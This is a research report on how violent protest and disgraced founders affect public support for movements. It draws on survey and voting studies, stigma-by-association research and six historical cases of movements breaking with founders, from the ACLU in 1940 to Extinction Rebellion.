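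Support fell significantly among weak supporters, opponents and people who were indifferent, but not among core supporters, according to Peace Science Digest's *Movement Violence Can Lead to a Decline in Public Support*. Muñoz and Anduiza expected this, because committed supporters tend to hear and accept the movement's account of who started the trouble. Activists who judge a riot by their friends' reactions would therefore miss most of the loss of support. The comparison between these groups is less reliable than the average, because the riots may have changed how people described their sympathies. The 12-point drop also includes the effects of the eviction, the riot police and the politicians' condemnations, all of which usually accompany a real riot.

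Muñoz and Anduiza doubt that most citizens know a movement well enough to tell its moderates from its radicals. This was especially hard with 15M, because it had broken up into many small local groups and its Gràcia assembly had met in the squat. Friends of the Earth, by contrast, had its own name and a reputation that long predated Just Stop Oil. A movement trying to separate from its founders may look more like 15M than Friends of the Earth.

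Wasow's research on the 1960s uses election results instead of polls, since people may not act on what they tell an interviewer. He counted a county as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants or arrests took place within 100 miles in the two years before an election. Among counties that were at least 90 per cent white, exposure to violent protest lowered the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 2.2 to 5.4 percentage points compared with similar counties.

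Violent protests broke out in 137 places after Martin Luther King was murdered on 4 April 1968. Because fewer people protest in the rain, Wasow used rainfall in the following week to predict where violence would occur, then tested whether the predicted violence was related to the vote in November. He estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain in the days before the murder, or later in April when there were few protests, had no such relation to the vote. This supports the assumption that rain affected the election only through the violence.

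Simpler comparisons for the same month gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Wasow then simulated the election 10,000 times without the riots, assuming that they had lowered the Democratic vote by about 2 points in each exposed county. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who narrowly lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75 per cent of the simulations.

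Violence does not always push voters away from a cause. Wasow cites a finding by Enos, Kaufman and Sands that a riot in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and increased support for certain ballot measures on education. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Enos cautions against applying Wasow's results to the present, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive and racial tension was near its peak. Different audiences may also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. *Interpreting Unrest* compared surveys from four American cities before and after the riots of 1967. White and black residents moved further apart on whether the rioters had legitimate grievances and whether the unrest would help black Americans.

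### The choice of comparison and time span

Every study of this kind has to decide whom to compare with the people who experienced a protest. Brehm and Gruhl compared Germans before a protest with Germans after it, so anything else that happened in the same fortnight could distort their result. They adjusted for elections, climate conferences and unusual weather, and found no effect when they tested dates without a protest. Streyczek compared places on the same days, which removed the effect of national news but also any effect that the protests had on the whole country through television. Wasow's comparison of near and distant counties also misses nationwide effects, since Americans everywhere watched the riots.

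Choosing how long a period to cover involves a similar trade-off. A short period leaves less time for other events to affect opinion, but researchers may mistake a brief reaction for a lasting change. Brehm and Gruhl still found higher concern in the fifth and sixth weeks after a protest. The gain for Friends of the Earth has no equivalent follow-up. Polls spanning two years, like More in Common's, can capture slow damage to a movement's reputation, but any change they find has many other possible causes.

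| Act | Outcome measured | Direction | Size | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25, 2022 | Identification with Friends of the Earth | Up | 0.14 points for each extra point of awareness | 10 to 17 days |
| The same protests | Support for climate policies | Slightly down (could be chance) | 0.05 points for each extra point of awareness | 10 to 17 days |
| German climate marches and blockades, 2016 to 2020 | Share of people concerned about climate change | Up | 1.2 percentage points | 14 days before and after |
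| Last Generation protests, 2022 | Support for the Green Party | Slightly up (could be chance) | 1.3 percentage points | 14 days before and after |
| Growth of street blockades in Germany | Support for the climate movement | Down, with many possible causes | 34 percentage points | 2021 to 2023 |
| Riots in Barcelona, 2016 | Support for the 15M movement | Down | 12 percentage points | One round of survey interviews |
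| Nonviolent civil rights protests, 1960s | Democratic share of the presidential vote | Up | 1.6 to 2.5 per cent | Up to two years |
| Violent protests after King's murder, 1968 | Democratic share of the presidential vote | Down | 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points in simple comparisons; 5.6 to 7.9 using rainfall | Seven months |

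## Research on stigma by association and public disavowal

Researchers who study radical flanks usually vary the radical group's behavior but not its tie to the moderates. Others have studied such ties among film artists, software companies and religious minorities. Their evidence applies to movements only by analogy, but it shows what can happen to people who did nothing wrong themselves but are connected to someone stigmatized.

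### Stigma from a scandal and stigma from identity

Most of this research starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1963 book *Stigma*, which describes a stigma as a mark that discredits its bearer. The mark may be a physical trait, a supposed flaw of character, or membership of a despised group. Goffman noticed that some of the discredit also reaches people close to the bearer, such as the wife of a mental patient or the daughter of an ex-convict, and called this courtesy stigma. He thought it gave people a reason to avoid or end such relationships.

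Goffman wrote about individuals, and most later researchers have too. *Stigma beyond levels* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 239 articles on stigma, of which 138 dealt mainly with individuals and only 25 with organisations.

*Against all odds* (Hudson, 2008) distinguishes event stigma from core stigma in organisations. Event stigma comes from a single unusual episode, such as an industrial crisis, while core stigma comes from what an organisation is, what it does and whom it serves. Hudson thought organisations could recover from event stigma but not from core stigma, although those with core stigma often survive.

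If a movement's founders are disgraced by a fraud, a later group can publish its accounts and wait for people to forget. But if the public objects to the founders' beliefs and the later group shares most of them, breaking with the founders does not remove the objection. Opponents therefore have a reason to turn event stigma into core stigma, for example by arguing that the fraud followed from the founders' ethics. Effective altruism faced event stigma after FTX and something closer to core stigma after the OpenAI affair.

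### Working with someone on the Hollywood blacklist

In the early 1950s, Hollywood employers blacklisted about 300 actors, writers and others they suspected of being communists. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao used this blacklist to measure stigma by association in *Stained Red* (2010). They studied artists who were not blacklisted themselves but had worked with someone who later was. Stanford GSB (2010) gives the study's main estimates.

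| Artists who were not on the blacklist | Fall in the chance of finding work after a co-worker's blacklisting |
|---|---|
| All artists with a blacklisted former co-worker | 13% |
| Actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer | 20% |
| Artists who had appeared in a top-ten box-office film | 16% |
| Similar artists in less successful films | 10% |
| Oscar winners | 9% |

If the 13 per cent is a relative fall, an artist's 50 per cent chance of work would have dropped to about 44 per cent. Working with a blacklisted artist on a single film was enough to do harm. The penalty also applied to people who had done so before the blacklist existed, when they could not have known it would matter.

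This is discouraging for a group that hopes to defend itself by saying its ties to the founders date from before the scandal. A boundary in time did help in the psychological experiments described earlier, but the researchers had pointed it out to participants. Nobody pointed it out to Hollywood's employers, who also had a strong reason to be careful. An employer could think an actor was loyal and still choose someone else to avoid having to explain hiring that actor.

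Artists who had appeared in hit films did worse than those in less successful ones, perhaps because more people had seen their names beside a blacklisted artist's. Oscar winners also suffered, but less. Being well known may therefore make a tie more visible, while a reputation of one's own may offset part of the damage. This qualifies the earlier suggestion that stigmatized founders harm obscure organisations most.

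The blacklist study is observational, and artists with similar politics may have sought each other out, so employers might have been punishing an actor's own suspected views. That explanation fits less well with the finding that actors lost most from ties to writers, who did a different job and probably had little say in casting. This finding is also relevant to founders, who usually supply a movement's ideas. Employers may have worried more about who had written an actor's lines than about who had acted alongside them, but the estimates do not establish the reason.

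The stigma of association can also outlast the original one. *Stained Red* covers the years when the blacklist was damaging. *Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets* finds that as the blacklist lost its force, the employment penalty was larger for former co-workers than for the blacklisted artists themselves. The proposed explanation is that employers recognized and corrected for their prejudice against blacklisted people but never noticed their prejudice against the associates. An additional experiment found the same pattern for physical disability. If a group waits for its founders' reputation to recover, its own may recover more slowly.

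### When a competitor commits fraud

Hollywood artists gained nothing from a colleague's disgrace in these estimates, but a business may gain customers when a competitor is caught cheating. Naumovska and Lavie tried to separate this gain from the stigma in *When an industry peer is accused of financial misconduct* (2021). They studied 242 publicly traded American software companies between 1991 and 2001, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, took action over 16 cases of false accounts.

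Researchers used a list of 464 product functions to calculate how far each pair of companies' products overlapped, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They then compared each company's share price over three days around the announcement with the price expected without it. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain* reports that the accused companies lost about 31 per cent of their value on average, while companies that nobody had accused lost about 2 per cent.

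The loss at first grew with a competitor's similarity to the accused company, because investors suspected that similar companies had done similar things. Raising the overlap from the average of 0.26 to 0.59 added about half a percentage point to a competitor's loss. Among very similar companies, the expected gain in customers began to outweigh the suspicion, and above an overlap of about 0.9 the net effect was positive. Only five or six of an accused company's 76 or so competitors were that similar.

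Similarity to a company in trouble can increase both the stigma and the gain. A company is worst off when it is similar enough to look suspect but not similar enough to replace the one in trouble. A charity that could take over a disgraced charity's programmes might attract its donors, while one that only belongs to the same movement would come under suspicion and gain no donations.

An important limit of the comparison is that overlap measures how directly two companies compete, not whether one funds the other. A group may closely resemble its founders and still be harmed by their downfall if it depends on their grants instead of competing with them for funding.

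Stigma by association also depends on who is judging. Hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in the companies closest to the accused one, while banks and insurers did not. INSEAD Knowledge attributes much of the stigma to less expert investors who assume guilt by association. The test left out private investors, so the evidence about the least expert audience is indirect. If donors behave like investors, a specialist foundation should be better than the general public at distinguishing between a movement's organisations.

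Another study of accusations of accounting fraud, *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals*, found that rivals gained in industries with little competition and lost in highly competitive ones. The losses were greater where the accusation was severe and where outsiders had trouble assessing the rival's affairs. This gives an organisation with disgraced associates a reason to open its books, whether or not it comments on them. *The spillover effects of financial misconduct on the value of cash* also found that innocent firms could be harmed or helped, depending on how similar their products were.

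### Statements by leaders after an attack

Unlike the artists and companies in these studies, Muslim leaders in the United States often have to speak publicly, because journalists and politicians ask them to condemn attacks by Muslim extremists. In *Damned If You Do, Damned If You Don't*, Lane, Saleem and Noor tested what non-Muslim Americans thought of such statements.

Three experiments had 472, 333 and 397 participants. The first came a few weeks after the 2016 bombings in Brussels, the second concerned the nightclub shooting in Orlando the same year, and the third used an invented attack in Oslo. All participants read a news article that quoted a Muslim American leader. Versions of the article varied in whether the leader expressed empathy for the victims, and in whether the leader accepted some responsibility on behalf of the Muslim community or denied it.

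Participants were slightly more satisfied with the statement when it expressed empathy. After the Brussels bombings, their satisfaction averaged 3.77 out of 5 with empathy and 3.51 without. For the invented attack, the averages were 3.63 and 3.32. The difference for Orlando could have been due to chance. In all three experiments, participants thought a leader who expressed empathy was less likely to be speaking under outside pressure.

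Accepting responsibility was riskier. It raised satisfaction slightly in the Brussels experiment and made no difference in the other two. In all three experiments, participants thought the community felt guiltier when its leader accepted responsibility (about 3.1 or 3.2 out of 5) than when the leader denied it (2.6 to 2.8). In the Oslo experiment, participants who perceived more guilt also blamed Muslim Americans more for an attack they had nothing to do with. This indirect effect was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and accepting responsibility had no detectable overall effect on blame.

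These results support disavowals that express concern for the victims without accepting guilt on behalf of people who did nothing. But the leaders in the experiments had in fact played no part in the attacks. If an organisation took a fraudster's money, flatly denying responsibility could do more damage once reporters look at its accounts.

The experiments do not show whether a leader should speak at all. Lane and colleagues tried to include versions without a statement or without any mention of responsibility, but dropped them because the results were not comparable. The experiments also varied only what the leader said, not what the leader did. On average, participants leaned towards agreeing that the leader was speaking to avoid criticism or protect the community's image, though many also saw real sympathy. They might have been less suspicious of a leader who had given something up to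 speak, as the theory of costly signals predicts, but the experiments did not test this.

### Critics from inside the group

A person can also disavow a group by attacking all of it. *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Falk, 2018) included such an attack in an experiment with 1,765 non-Muslim Americans. Participants watched one of nine short videos or none, then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible Muslims in general were for the bombing of Brussels airport.

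People who watched no video gave an average answer of 30, compared with 40 among those who watched a Syrian-born woman describe Islam and Muslims as violent and backward. A speaker from inside a group can apparently harm it, but the experiment did not include the same speech from an outsider, so it cannot show how much her background added.

The other eight videos were meant to reduce blame, and only one clearly did. It was an interview in which the Muslim American activist Linda Sarsour pointed out that people blame all Muslims for Muslim extremists but do not blame all Christians for Christian ones. The average answer after this video was 21, compared with 31 after a TED talk about the diversity of Muslim communities worldwide, which had no detectable effect. One of eight videos might succeed by chance, but Bruneau and colleagues found the interview's effect again in a new sample.

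Both findings are useful to a group leaving its founders. If the group tells the public that the whole movement is rotten, it may increase the blame on everyone who still looks like part of the movement, which for a while will include the group itself. Simply explaining that the movement contains many different organisations may achieve little. Asking why people blame this movement for one criminal, when they would not blame another movement for one, seems more promising.

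However, the analogy is loose because most Muslims have no connection to a bomber in Brussels, whereas a movement's founders did shape it. An appeal to fairness works best when the blame is plainly unfair. The videos also did not change participants' support for anti-Muslim policies, so changing whom people blame may not change what they want done. A later exercise based on the same idea of hypocrisy did reduce hostile behaviour.

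### Denials that leave a suspicion behind

A denial may also fail to remove the suspicion it answers, as studies of corrected news reports suggest. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes experiments in which participants read an account that cast suspicion on someone's son, followed by a correction. The correction reduced their use of the false account but did not eliminate it. It worked less well when the account had only hinted at the son's guilt than when it had said outright that he was a suspect. A stronger correction did not solve the problem.

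Opponents of a movement often prefer to hint, for example by listing an organisation's donors without accusing it of anything. These results suggest that such a list would be harder to answer than an open charge of fraud. The correction still helped, so the results do not show that a denial is worse than silence. They also concern false stories, and if the founders really did fund an organisation, it has nothing to correct and can only argue about what the tie means.

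### How committed members react

A disavowal reaches a movement's own members as well as the public. Committed members may see no need for one, as in Barcelona, where the 2016 riots barely changed the opinions of the movement's core supporters. They may also resent being asked to apologise. In a survey described in ISPU's *Who Thinks Muslim Leaders Should Condemn Terrorism?*, about 45 per cent of Muslims who attended a mosque at least weekly thought community leaders should condemn terrorist acts, compared with 65 per cent of those who attended less often. ISPU warns against attributing the gap simply to religious identity, since practical considerations may explain much of it. The result also does not show that regular attenders were more sympathetic to terrorism, because the question was only about whether leaders should speak.

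Political scientists have studied a similar problem in parties. One theory holds that criticism from a leader's own side is especially believable because the critic has something to lose. Filindra and Harbridge-Yong (2020) challenge this view in *How Do Partisans Navigate Elite Intra-group Dissent?* They argue that party members tend to side with their leader, even when the leader misbehaves, and punish the critic. They expect members to turn against the leader only if the offence is very serious and the critic has high standing in the party.

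Outsiders may thus believe a critic because the criticism angers the critic's own members, so a group's leaders cannot easily gain credibility with outsiders without angering their members. But some founders, unlike a serving president or party leader, have retired or already lost their authority. Members may care less about defending them than about defending a leader who can still win the next election.

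### The choices open to a group

Silence is the hardest choice to assess because none of the flank experiments described earlier compared silent moderates with outspoken ones, though a rough comparison across those experiments favours speaking out. The stigmatized side can also choose silence. Hudson and Okhuysen (2009), in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, studied how men's bathhouses avoided unwelcome attention and kept their stigma from spreading to customers, suppliers and regulators. Founders could similarly try to protect the groups they fund by staying out of the news.

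The evidence on relabelling comes mostly from case studies of companies. Zhang and colleagues cite research on medical cannabis firms, which together promoted an image of healing and patients' rights, and on makers of fine wine in Ontario, who hid their history of using cheaper grapes. A new label suits a stigma that attaches to a category, because the organisation can try to leave the category, but it is a poor way to hide a founding history that anyone can look up. These case studies also show what companies did more clearly than how customers would have behaved without the relabelling.

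The closest parallel to refusing money is giving up a profitable but stigmatized business. In research that Zhang and colleagues review, firms abandoned their nuclear power units to escape the stigma of nuclear energy. Arms manufacturers chose the cheaper option of also working in civil aviation, which drew attention away from weapons. An organisation that cannot afford to refuse its founders' grants could likewise add other donors and work. Neither example shows how the public responds to a refused donation. The Hollywood results suggest that refusing the next grant may not undo the effect of the last one, since past ties were enough for people to lose work.

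Public condemnation has the best experimental support, but only under certain conditions. In *They're going too far*, it helped Austrian climate activists only when the group they condemned used radical tactics. The experiments on Muslim leaders favour a statement that shows concern for the victims, and the video experiment suggests criticising particular people or acts instead of the whole movement. Participants in all of these studies read or watched a single message, and none of the studies involved founders who still paid the speaker.

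A movement gives up more by expelling a founder than by issuing a statement, so outsiders should find expulsion more convincing, but the experiments described here did not test this. Research on who denounces whom gives some reason for doubt. Negro and Goodman (2015), in *Niche Overlap and Discrediting Acts*, studied artists whom Congress called to testify about communism in Hollywood. The artists were more likely to inform on people whose careers resembled their own, and who therefore competed with them for jobs. This fits the idea that rivalry encourages people to discredit each other, although people with similar careers may also have known more about one another. Outsiders could suspect rivalry when the people who expel a founder then take over the founder's position or funding.

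## Six movements that cut off founders or early members

No experiment has tested what happens when a movement removes a founder, but there are six well-known cases from 1940 to 2020. Some of the people who left had started the organisation, while others had joined early and become just as embarrassing to it.

### The American Civil Liberties Union, 1940

Elizabeth Gurley Flynn was a charter member of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has defended the Bill of Rights since 1920. She had been a union organiser since her teens, and the ACLU existed partly to protect people like her from arrest. In 1937 she joined the Communist Party and told the board, which re-elected her unanimously two years later.

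By then communists were becoming a liability. Congressman Martin Dies, who chaired the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), had called for the prosecution of the ACLU. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany, and American communists defended it. *Of Pragmatism and Principle* (Neuborne, 2006) points out that the first demand for a purge of the board came from the left. Norman Thomas, the Socialist Party's best-known figure, made it that December in an article in a party newspaper.

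On 5 February 1940 the ACLU barred supporters of "totalitarian dictatorship in any country" from its governing committees and staff, though not from membership. Post (1995), in *Partisanship within the American Civil Liberties Union*, describes how the ACLU's director, Roger Baldwin, and a colleague had drafted the resolution without most of the board knowing. The chairman, Harry Ward, resigned in protest. Flynn refused to resign, so the board held a six-hour hearing on 7 May. Nobody gave an example of her acting against civil liberties. Her accusers voted, but Flynn was waiting outside and did not. The vote on her party membership was 9 to 9, and the new chairman broke the tie against her.

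The ACLU lost few members over the break. Post counts 36 resignations besides Ward's. Five of the most active local committees objected, but 755 of the 921 members who answered an informal poll approved of the resolution. Newspapers that had rarely praised the ACLU now did. Membership grew from 9,000 in 1950 to more than 60,000 by 1962, according to Primary Source Media's *Guide to the Microfilm Edition of American Civil Liberties Union Archives, 1950–1990* (2005), which attributes much of the growth to new local affiliates. The purge therefore did not cripple the organisation, but it probably doesn't explain the growth.

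Baldwin and others hoped that the resolution, together with quiet cooperation with the FBI, would protect the ACLU from accusations that it was a communist front, but the attacks continued. As part of this cooperation, the ACLU did not publicise the FBI's violations of civil rights, yet the FBI kept the organisation under massive surveillance. According to the ACLU (2010), Senator Joseph McCarthy singled out Dorothy Kenyon, a board member who had voted to keep Flynn, in 1950. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, was still demanding an investigation of the ACLU in 1962, according to Today in Civil Liberties History.

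Neuborne, a former national legal director of the ACLU, once saw Flynn's expulsion as a betrayal but came to think that the case for barring communist leaders was stronger than most people assume. He compares the ACLU with the American Committee for Protection of Foreign Born, an immigrants' rights group that Baldwin also founded, which welcomed communists into key positions when the ACLU barred them. By 1944 the committee was attacking the ACLU for challenging the internment of Japanese Americans, because the party opposed any help to "pro-Japanese" elements. Neuborne believes the committee also put the party's strategy ahead of immigrants' interests in a crucial Supreme Court case. This comparison supports keeping people who follow a party line from controlling an organization. It is weaker support for removing Flynn, since nobody showed that she had distorted the ACLU's policy. Neuborne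 concedes that expelling her made the ACLU's protests less credible when the government moved against communists.

Flynn ran for Congress in 1942 and won more than 50,000 votes. She later spent two years in prison over her party membership, became the party's chair in 1961 and died in Moscow in 1964. The ACLU rescinded the resolution in 1967 according to Post, or in 1968 according to a history quoted in *Historical Timeline*. In April 1976 its board voted 32 to 18 to apologise to her.

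### The Congress of Industrial Organizations, 1949 to 1950

The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) began in 1935 as a committee within the American Federation of Labor (AFL) to organise workers in heavy industry. *CIO Anticommunist Drive* describes communists as skilled, dedicated and critically important in the early organising of several of the CIO's main unions, though they did not start the CIO itself. In *Left Out*, the sociologists Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin (2002) studied 38 of the unions at the CIO's 1946 convention, 18 of which anti-communist observers had classed as left-wing or communist-dominated. They quote an estimate that about 1.37 million people, a quarter of the CIO's members, were in unions with communist-aligned leaders.

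The Cold War made these unions a liability. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 required union officers to sign sworn statements that they were not communists, and a union whose officers refused lost access to the federal labour board. Members did not necessarily share the public's alarm. In 1948, 94 per cent of the rank and file in the West Coast longshoremen's union voted that its president, Harry Bridges, and other officers should refuse to sign.

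In May 1949 the CIO's president, Philip Murray, told 12 left-wing unions to follow the federation's anti-communist policy or face expulsion, according to Case Western Reserve University's *CIO (Purge) Convention*. The CIO began expelling unions at a convention in Cleveland that autumn and had expelled 11 by the time it finished in 1950. The largest was the United Electrical Workers (UE), the third-largest union in the CIO. UE says it had already withdrawn when the CIO "expelled" it.

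Time magazine put the loss at 700,000 members for the first eight unions and 80,000 for the next two, while UE puts it at a million for all 11. Both estimates are below 1.37 million partly because some leaders, such as Joe Curran of the seamen's union, broke with their communist allies and kept their unions in the CIO. The CIO also lost income, because its unions paid it dues for each member.

The CIO won back many of the electrical workers by setting up a rival to UE. The new union grew from no members to more than 300,000 in three years, according to its successor, IUE-CWA. UE shrank from a wartime peak of 600,000 members to 140,000 over about a decade. The end of war production must explain part of that drop. But the workers at General Electric and Westinghouse now belonged to several competing unions, which is unlikely to have helped them bargain.

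The CIO's standing with other anti-communists probably improved. The AFL had long threatened to throw out local unions that admitted communists, so the purge removed one difference between the two federations, which merged in 1955. The government concentrated on the expelled unions. It tried to deport a senior UE official, James Matles, and pursued Bridges until a court ruled for him in 1955.

Historians disagree about whether expelling the communist-led unions left the CIO better off. Critics on the anti-communist left, such as the sociologist C. Wright Mills, reported the charge that communist officials changed their policies to suit Moscow and ran their unions as dictatorships. Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin tested such claims against union data and found that the communist-led unions were more egalitarian than the others and the most progressive on class, race and gender. Koch, in *Anti-Communism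 in the American Labor Movement*, considers the expulsions decisive for the later course of American labour.

UE and the longshoremen continued to operate outside the CIO. UE kept bargaining national contracts with General Electric and Westinghouse. Bridges told Time that expulsion would "save us a lot of headaches".

### The Mattachine Society, 1953

Harry Hay, Chuck Rowland and Bob Hull, who had all been members of the Communist Party, helped start the Mattachine Society in Los Angeles at the start of the 1950s. OutHistory's *Harry Hay* dates the continuous history of gay organising in the United States from the society's founding. According to an entry on the *Mattachine Society*, the founders wanted a mass movement of homosexuals who would take militant, collective action. They ran the society in secret, and most members did not know who the founders were.

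Secrecy became a problem in the spring of 1953, when HUAC came to Los Angeles to investigate local communists. Members worried about communist infiltration, and some also suspected financial impropriety. At two meetings that April and May, the founders gave up control. Workers World, a communist newspaper sympathetic to the founders, quotes one of their opponents as later recalling that "we sort of took the organization out of the founders' hands". Citing the historian John D'Emilio, it also reports that another opponent, David Finn, gave the FBI copies of the society's constitution two weeks later.

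The new leaders wanted to show psychiatrists and other opinion-makers that homosexuals were reasonable, well-adjusted people. Membership soon declined, and only 42 people attended the May 1954 convention, according to EBSCO's *Mattachine Society Founded*. The national structure dissolved in 1961, though several chapters lasted longer.

One member the society lost was Gerry Brissette. In February 1953 its San Francisco Bay Area branch was little more than a useless mailing list. The Tangent Group's *Gerry Brissette* recounts that Brissette had made the branch active enough by April to send delegates to the convention, but that he became disillusioned with the society's new direction and drifted away. The decline may not have been wholly due to the change of leaders. HUAC's visit could have frightened members away from a society led by known communists at least as fast.

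Despite the break, the FBI investigated the society from 1953 to 1956, according to *All about the Mattachine Society, the first enducing U.S. gay rights group*. HUAC called Hay to testify in 1955, two years after he left, and decided he was insignificant. Hay later helped found another gay group, the Radical Faeries. His view of homosexuals as an oppressed minority, which many people in the early 1950s thought absurd, became common in the gay movement of the 1970s.

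It is debatable which side was more radical. The founders held more radical beliefs. But according to another entry on the *Mattachine Society*, they were reluctant to identify themselves publicly as homosexuals or as Mattachine's leaders, while the supposedly conservative newcomers used their real names. Doing so was a considerable personal risk in 1953.

### The International Lesbian and Gay Association, 1994

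The International Lesbian and Gay Association (ILGA) is a worldwide federation of gay rights groups. The North American Man/Boy Love Association (NAMBLA), which opposes age-of-consent laws, was an early member but not a founder. Its membership attracted little outside notice until ILGA gained access to the United Nations.

On 30 July 1993 the UN's Economic and Social Council gave ILGA consultative status, which lets an organisation attend meetings, speak and submit statements. Only Syria, Malaysia, Swaziland and Togo voted against. That October an American anti-gay publication, *Lambda Report*, told the press about NAMBLA's membership of ILGA. According to EBSCO's *U.N. Revokes Consultative Status of International Lesbian and Gay Association*, the United States then threatened to seek the withdrawal of ILGA's status unless it expelled NAMBLA and any similar group.

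ILGA complied in June 1994, when its world conference in New York expelled NAMBLA and two other groups by 214 votes to 30, according to *ILGA consultative status controversy*. The United States pressed for suspension anyway, and the Council suspended ILGA later that year. In October ILGA also suspended VSG, a Munich group that had spoken up for NAMBLA and refused to remove paedophile members. VSG left the following April.

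ILGA took 17 years to regain its consultative status. In 2002 the Council voted 29 to 17 against granting it. The committee that screens applications refused again in May 2011, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations Denies Status to International Lesbian and Gay Association* (2011). The full Council overruled the committee on 25 July, according to ECOSOC's *Application for consultative status* (2011). Xtra's *ILGA returns to the United Nations* gives the vote as 29 to 14, with five abstentions.

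Throughout those years some governments said that ILGA could not prove it had cut its ties to the expelled groups. Only its membership list could have answered the accusation, but ILGA kept the list private because publishing it would have endangered groups in countries where homosexuality was a crime. But some of the opposition had little to do with NAMBLA. According to a United Nations press release, committee members at an earlier session disputed both the strength of ILGA's condemnation of paedophilia and the idea of equality based on sexual orientation.

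ILGA survived the dispute and had more than 750 member organisations when it regained its status, according to ILGA's *ECOSOC*. In "Messages of Exclusion", the sociologist Joshua Gamson argues that the expulsion marked a shift in the symbolic boundaries of the gay and lesbian movement, according to OutHistory's summary. OutHistory also connects the hostility towards NAMBLA with the decline of gay liberation, the more radical politics of the 1970s. On this view, ILGA satisfied the United States and also redefined who counted as part of the movement. VSG, one of the groups that left, dissolved itself in 1998.

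### The Women's March, 2019

After Donald Trump's election in November 2016, Bob Bland, a fashion designer, and several other women separately proposed a march on Washington. According to Iowa State University's *Bob Bland*, they merged their plans and invited Tamika Mallory, Linda Sarsour and Carmen Perez to join Bland as co-chairs. Millions marched in January 2017. Mallory and Sarsour soon became the march's public face, though the idea had not been theirs.

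Calls for the leaders to resign began in March 2018, as The Forward's *Sarsour, Other Leaders Accused Of Anti-Semitism Leave Women's March* reports. Jewish Journal traces the accusations of anti-Semitism mainly to the warmth that Mallory, Sarsour and Perez had expressed towards Louis Farrakhan, leader of the Nation of Islam. That December, a magazine alleged that Mallory and Perez had made anti-Semitic remarks themselves. Critics also accused the leadership of financial mismanagement.

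Bland, Mallory and Sarsour left the Women's March board on 15 July 2019, but the organisation did not announce this until 16 September, when it named 16 new members, including three Jewish women. *Women's March cutting ties with three original board members accused of anti-Semitism* (Lang, 2019) presented the departures as a break. The organisation told CNN that it had "not cut ties" and that the three women's terms had ended, according to The Week's *Women's March changes leadership after anti-Semitism allegations, other missteps*. NewsOne obtained by-laws that supported this account. Perez, who had faced some of the same accusations, stayed on the board.

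The clearest losses came before the departures. Jewish Ledger (2019) reports that some local chapters, many of them independent of the national group, distanced themselves from the co-chairs. According to The Root's *The Women's March Enters a New Era*, the Democratic National Committee disappeared from the list of partners for the January 2019 march, and organisers in several major cities cancelled their events. It is hard to say whether the new board repaired any of this damage, because attendance had already fallen far below that of the first march and the pandemic soon stopped most large gatherings.

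It is also unclear whether critics felt they had won. One journalist quoted in Jewish Journal was shocked that the organisation had not found a way to disavow the alleged anti-Semitism and keep its leaders. Instead, it had lost three leaders without disavowing anything they had done. Mallory and Sarsour went on to help found Until Freedom, a racial justice group.

### Extinction Rebellion, 2019 to 2020

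Roger Hallam was one of the main founders of Extinction Rebellion (XR), a climate movement that began in Britain in 2018, and his writings on civil disobedience were central to it. In November 2019 he told the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that the Holocaust was "almost a normal event". DW's *XR co-founder* (2019) reports that XR's German branch distanced itself at once and declared that he was no longer welcome. According to The Independent, the British branch "unreservedly" denounced his remarks.

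The rest of the separation took another year. XR has no headquarters that can expel someone from the whole movement. Its Global Support team, which offers local groups money, training and help with publicity, reviewed how Hallam had affected the movement's growth, morale and press coverage. Extinction Rebellion's *XR Global support statement on Roger Hallam* (2020) concluded that he had done significant damage. It added that he no longer had a formal role in the British branch, and that he had never had one in Global Support and would not have one in future. Two months later he made allegations against the team and threatened a hunger strike, as Extinction Rebellion's *Clarification by XR Global Support on Separation from Roger Hallam* (2021) reports.

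It is unclear how the break affected XR's membership or income. XR's British branch later announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic, but this may have had little to do with Hallam. The Conversation's *Extinction Rebellion says we quit* compares the announcement with a similar statement from Climate Camp, a British direct-action group that ran from 2006 to 2010. It suggests that radical environmental groups seldom last long.

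Hallam went on to co-found Just Stop Oil, and in 2024 a court jailed him for helping to plan its protests on the M25. In Social Change Lab's survey, those protests were associated with slightly warmer feelings towards Friends of the Earth. A founder who embarrasses one organisation may thus start another that is visibly separate from it, which should make contrast more likely than when he belonged to the first.

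### Comparing the six breaks

| Case | Main pressure | Form of the break | Membership and access afterwards | Attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU, 1940 | Congress, the press and rival leftists | Vote to remove Flynn from the board | 36 resignations besides the chairman's; better press | FBI surveillance continued; McCarthy attacked a board member in 1950 |
| CIO, 1949 to 1950 | Federal law and anti-communist members | Expulsion of 11 unions | Lost up to a million members, then won many back; merged with the AFL in 1955 | Government pursued the expelled unions |
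| Mattachine, 1953 | HUAC's visit and worried members | Founders gave up control | Membership declined within a year | FBI investigated until 1956 |
| ILGA, 1994 | United States government | Conference vote to expel three groups | Lost UN status for 17 years | Governments repeated the accusation |
| Women's March, 2019 | Jewish organisations, the press and local chapters | Three leaders left as their terms ended | Unclear; the known losses came earlier | Some critics remained dissatisfied |
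| XR, 2019 to 2020 | Its own branches, after a press interview | Public statements; no further formal role | Unclear | Hallam himself attacked Global Support |

#### Do early breaks cost less?

The cases give little support to the idea that an organisation gains by parting with its founders early, before many people associate it with them. Mattachine was about three years old when its founders left, and it shrank. The ACLU was 20 years old when it removed Flynn, and it lost very few people.

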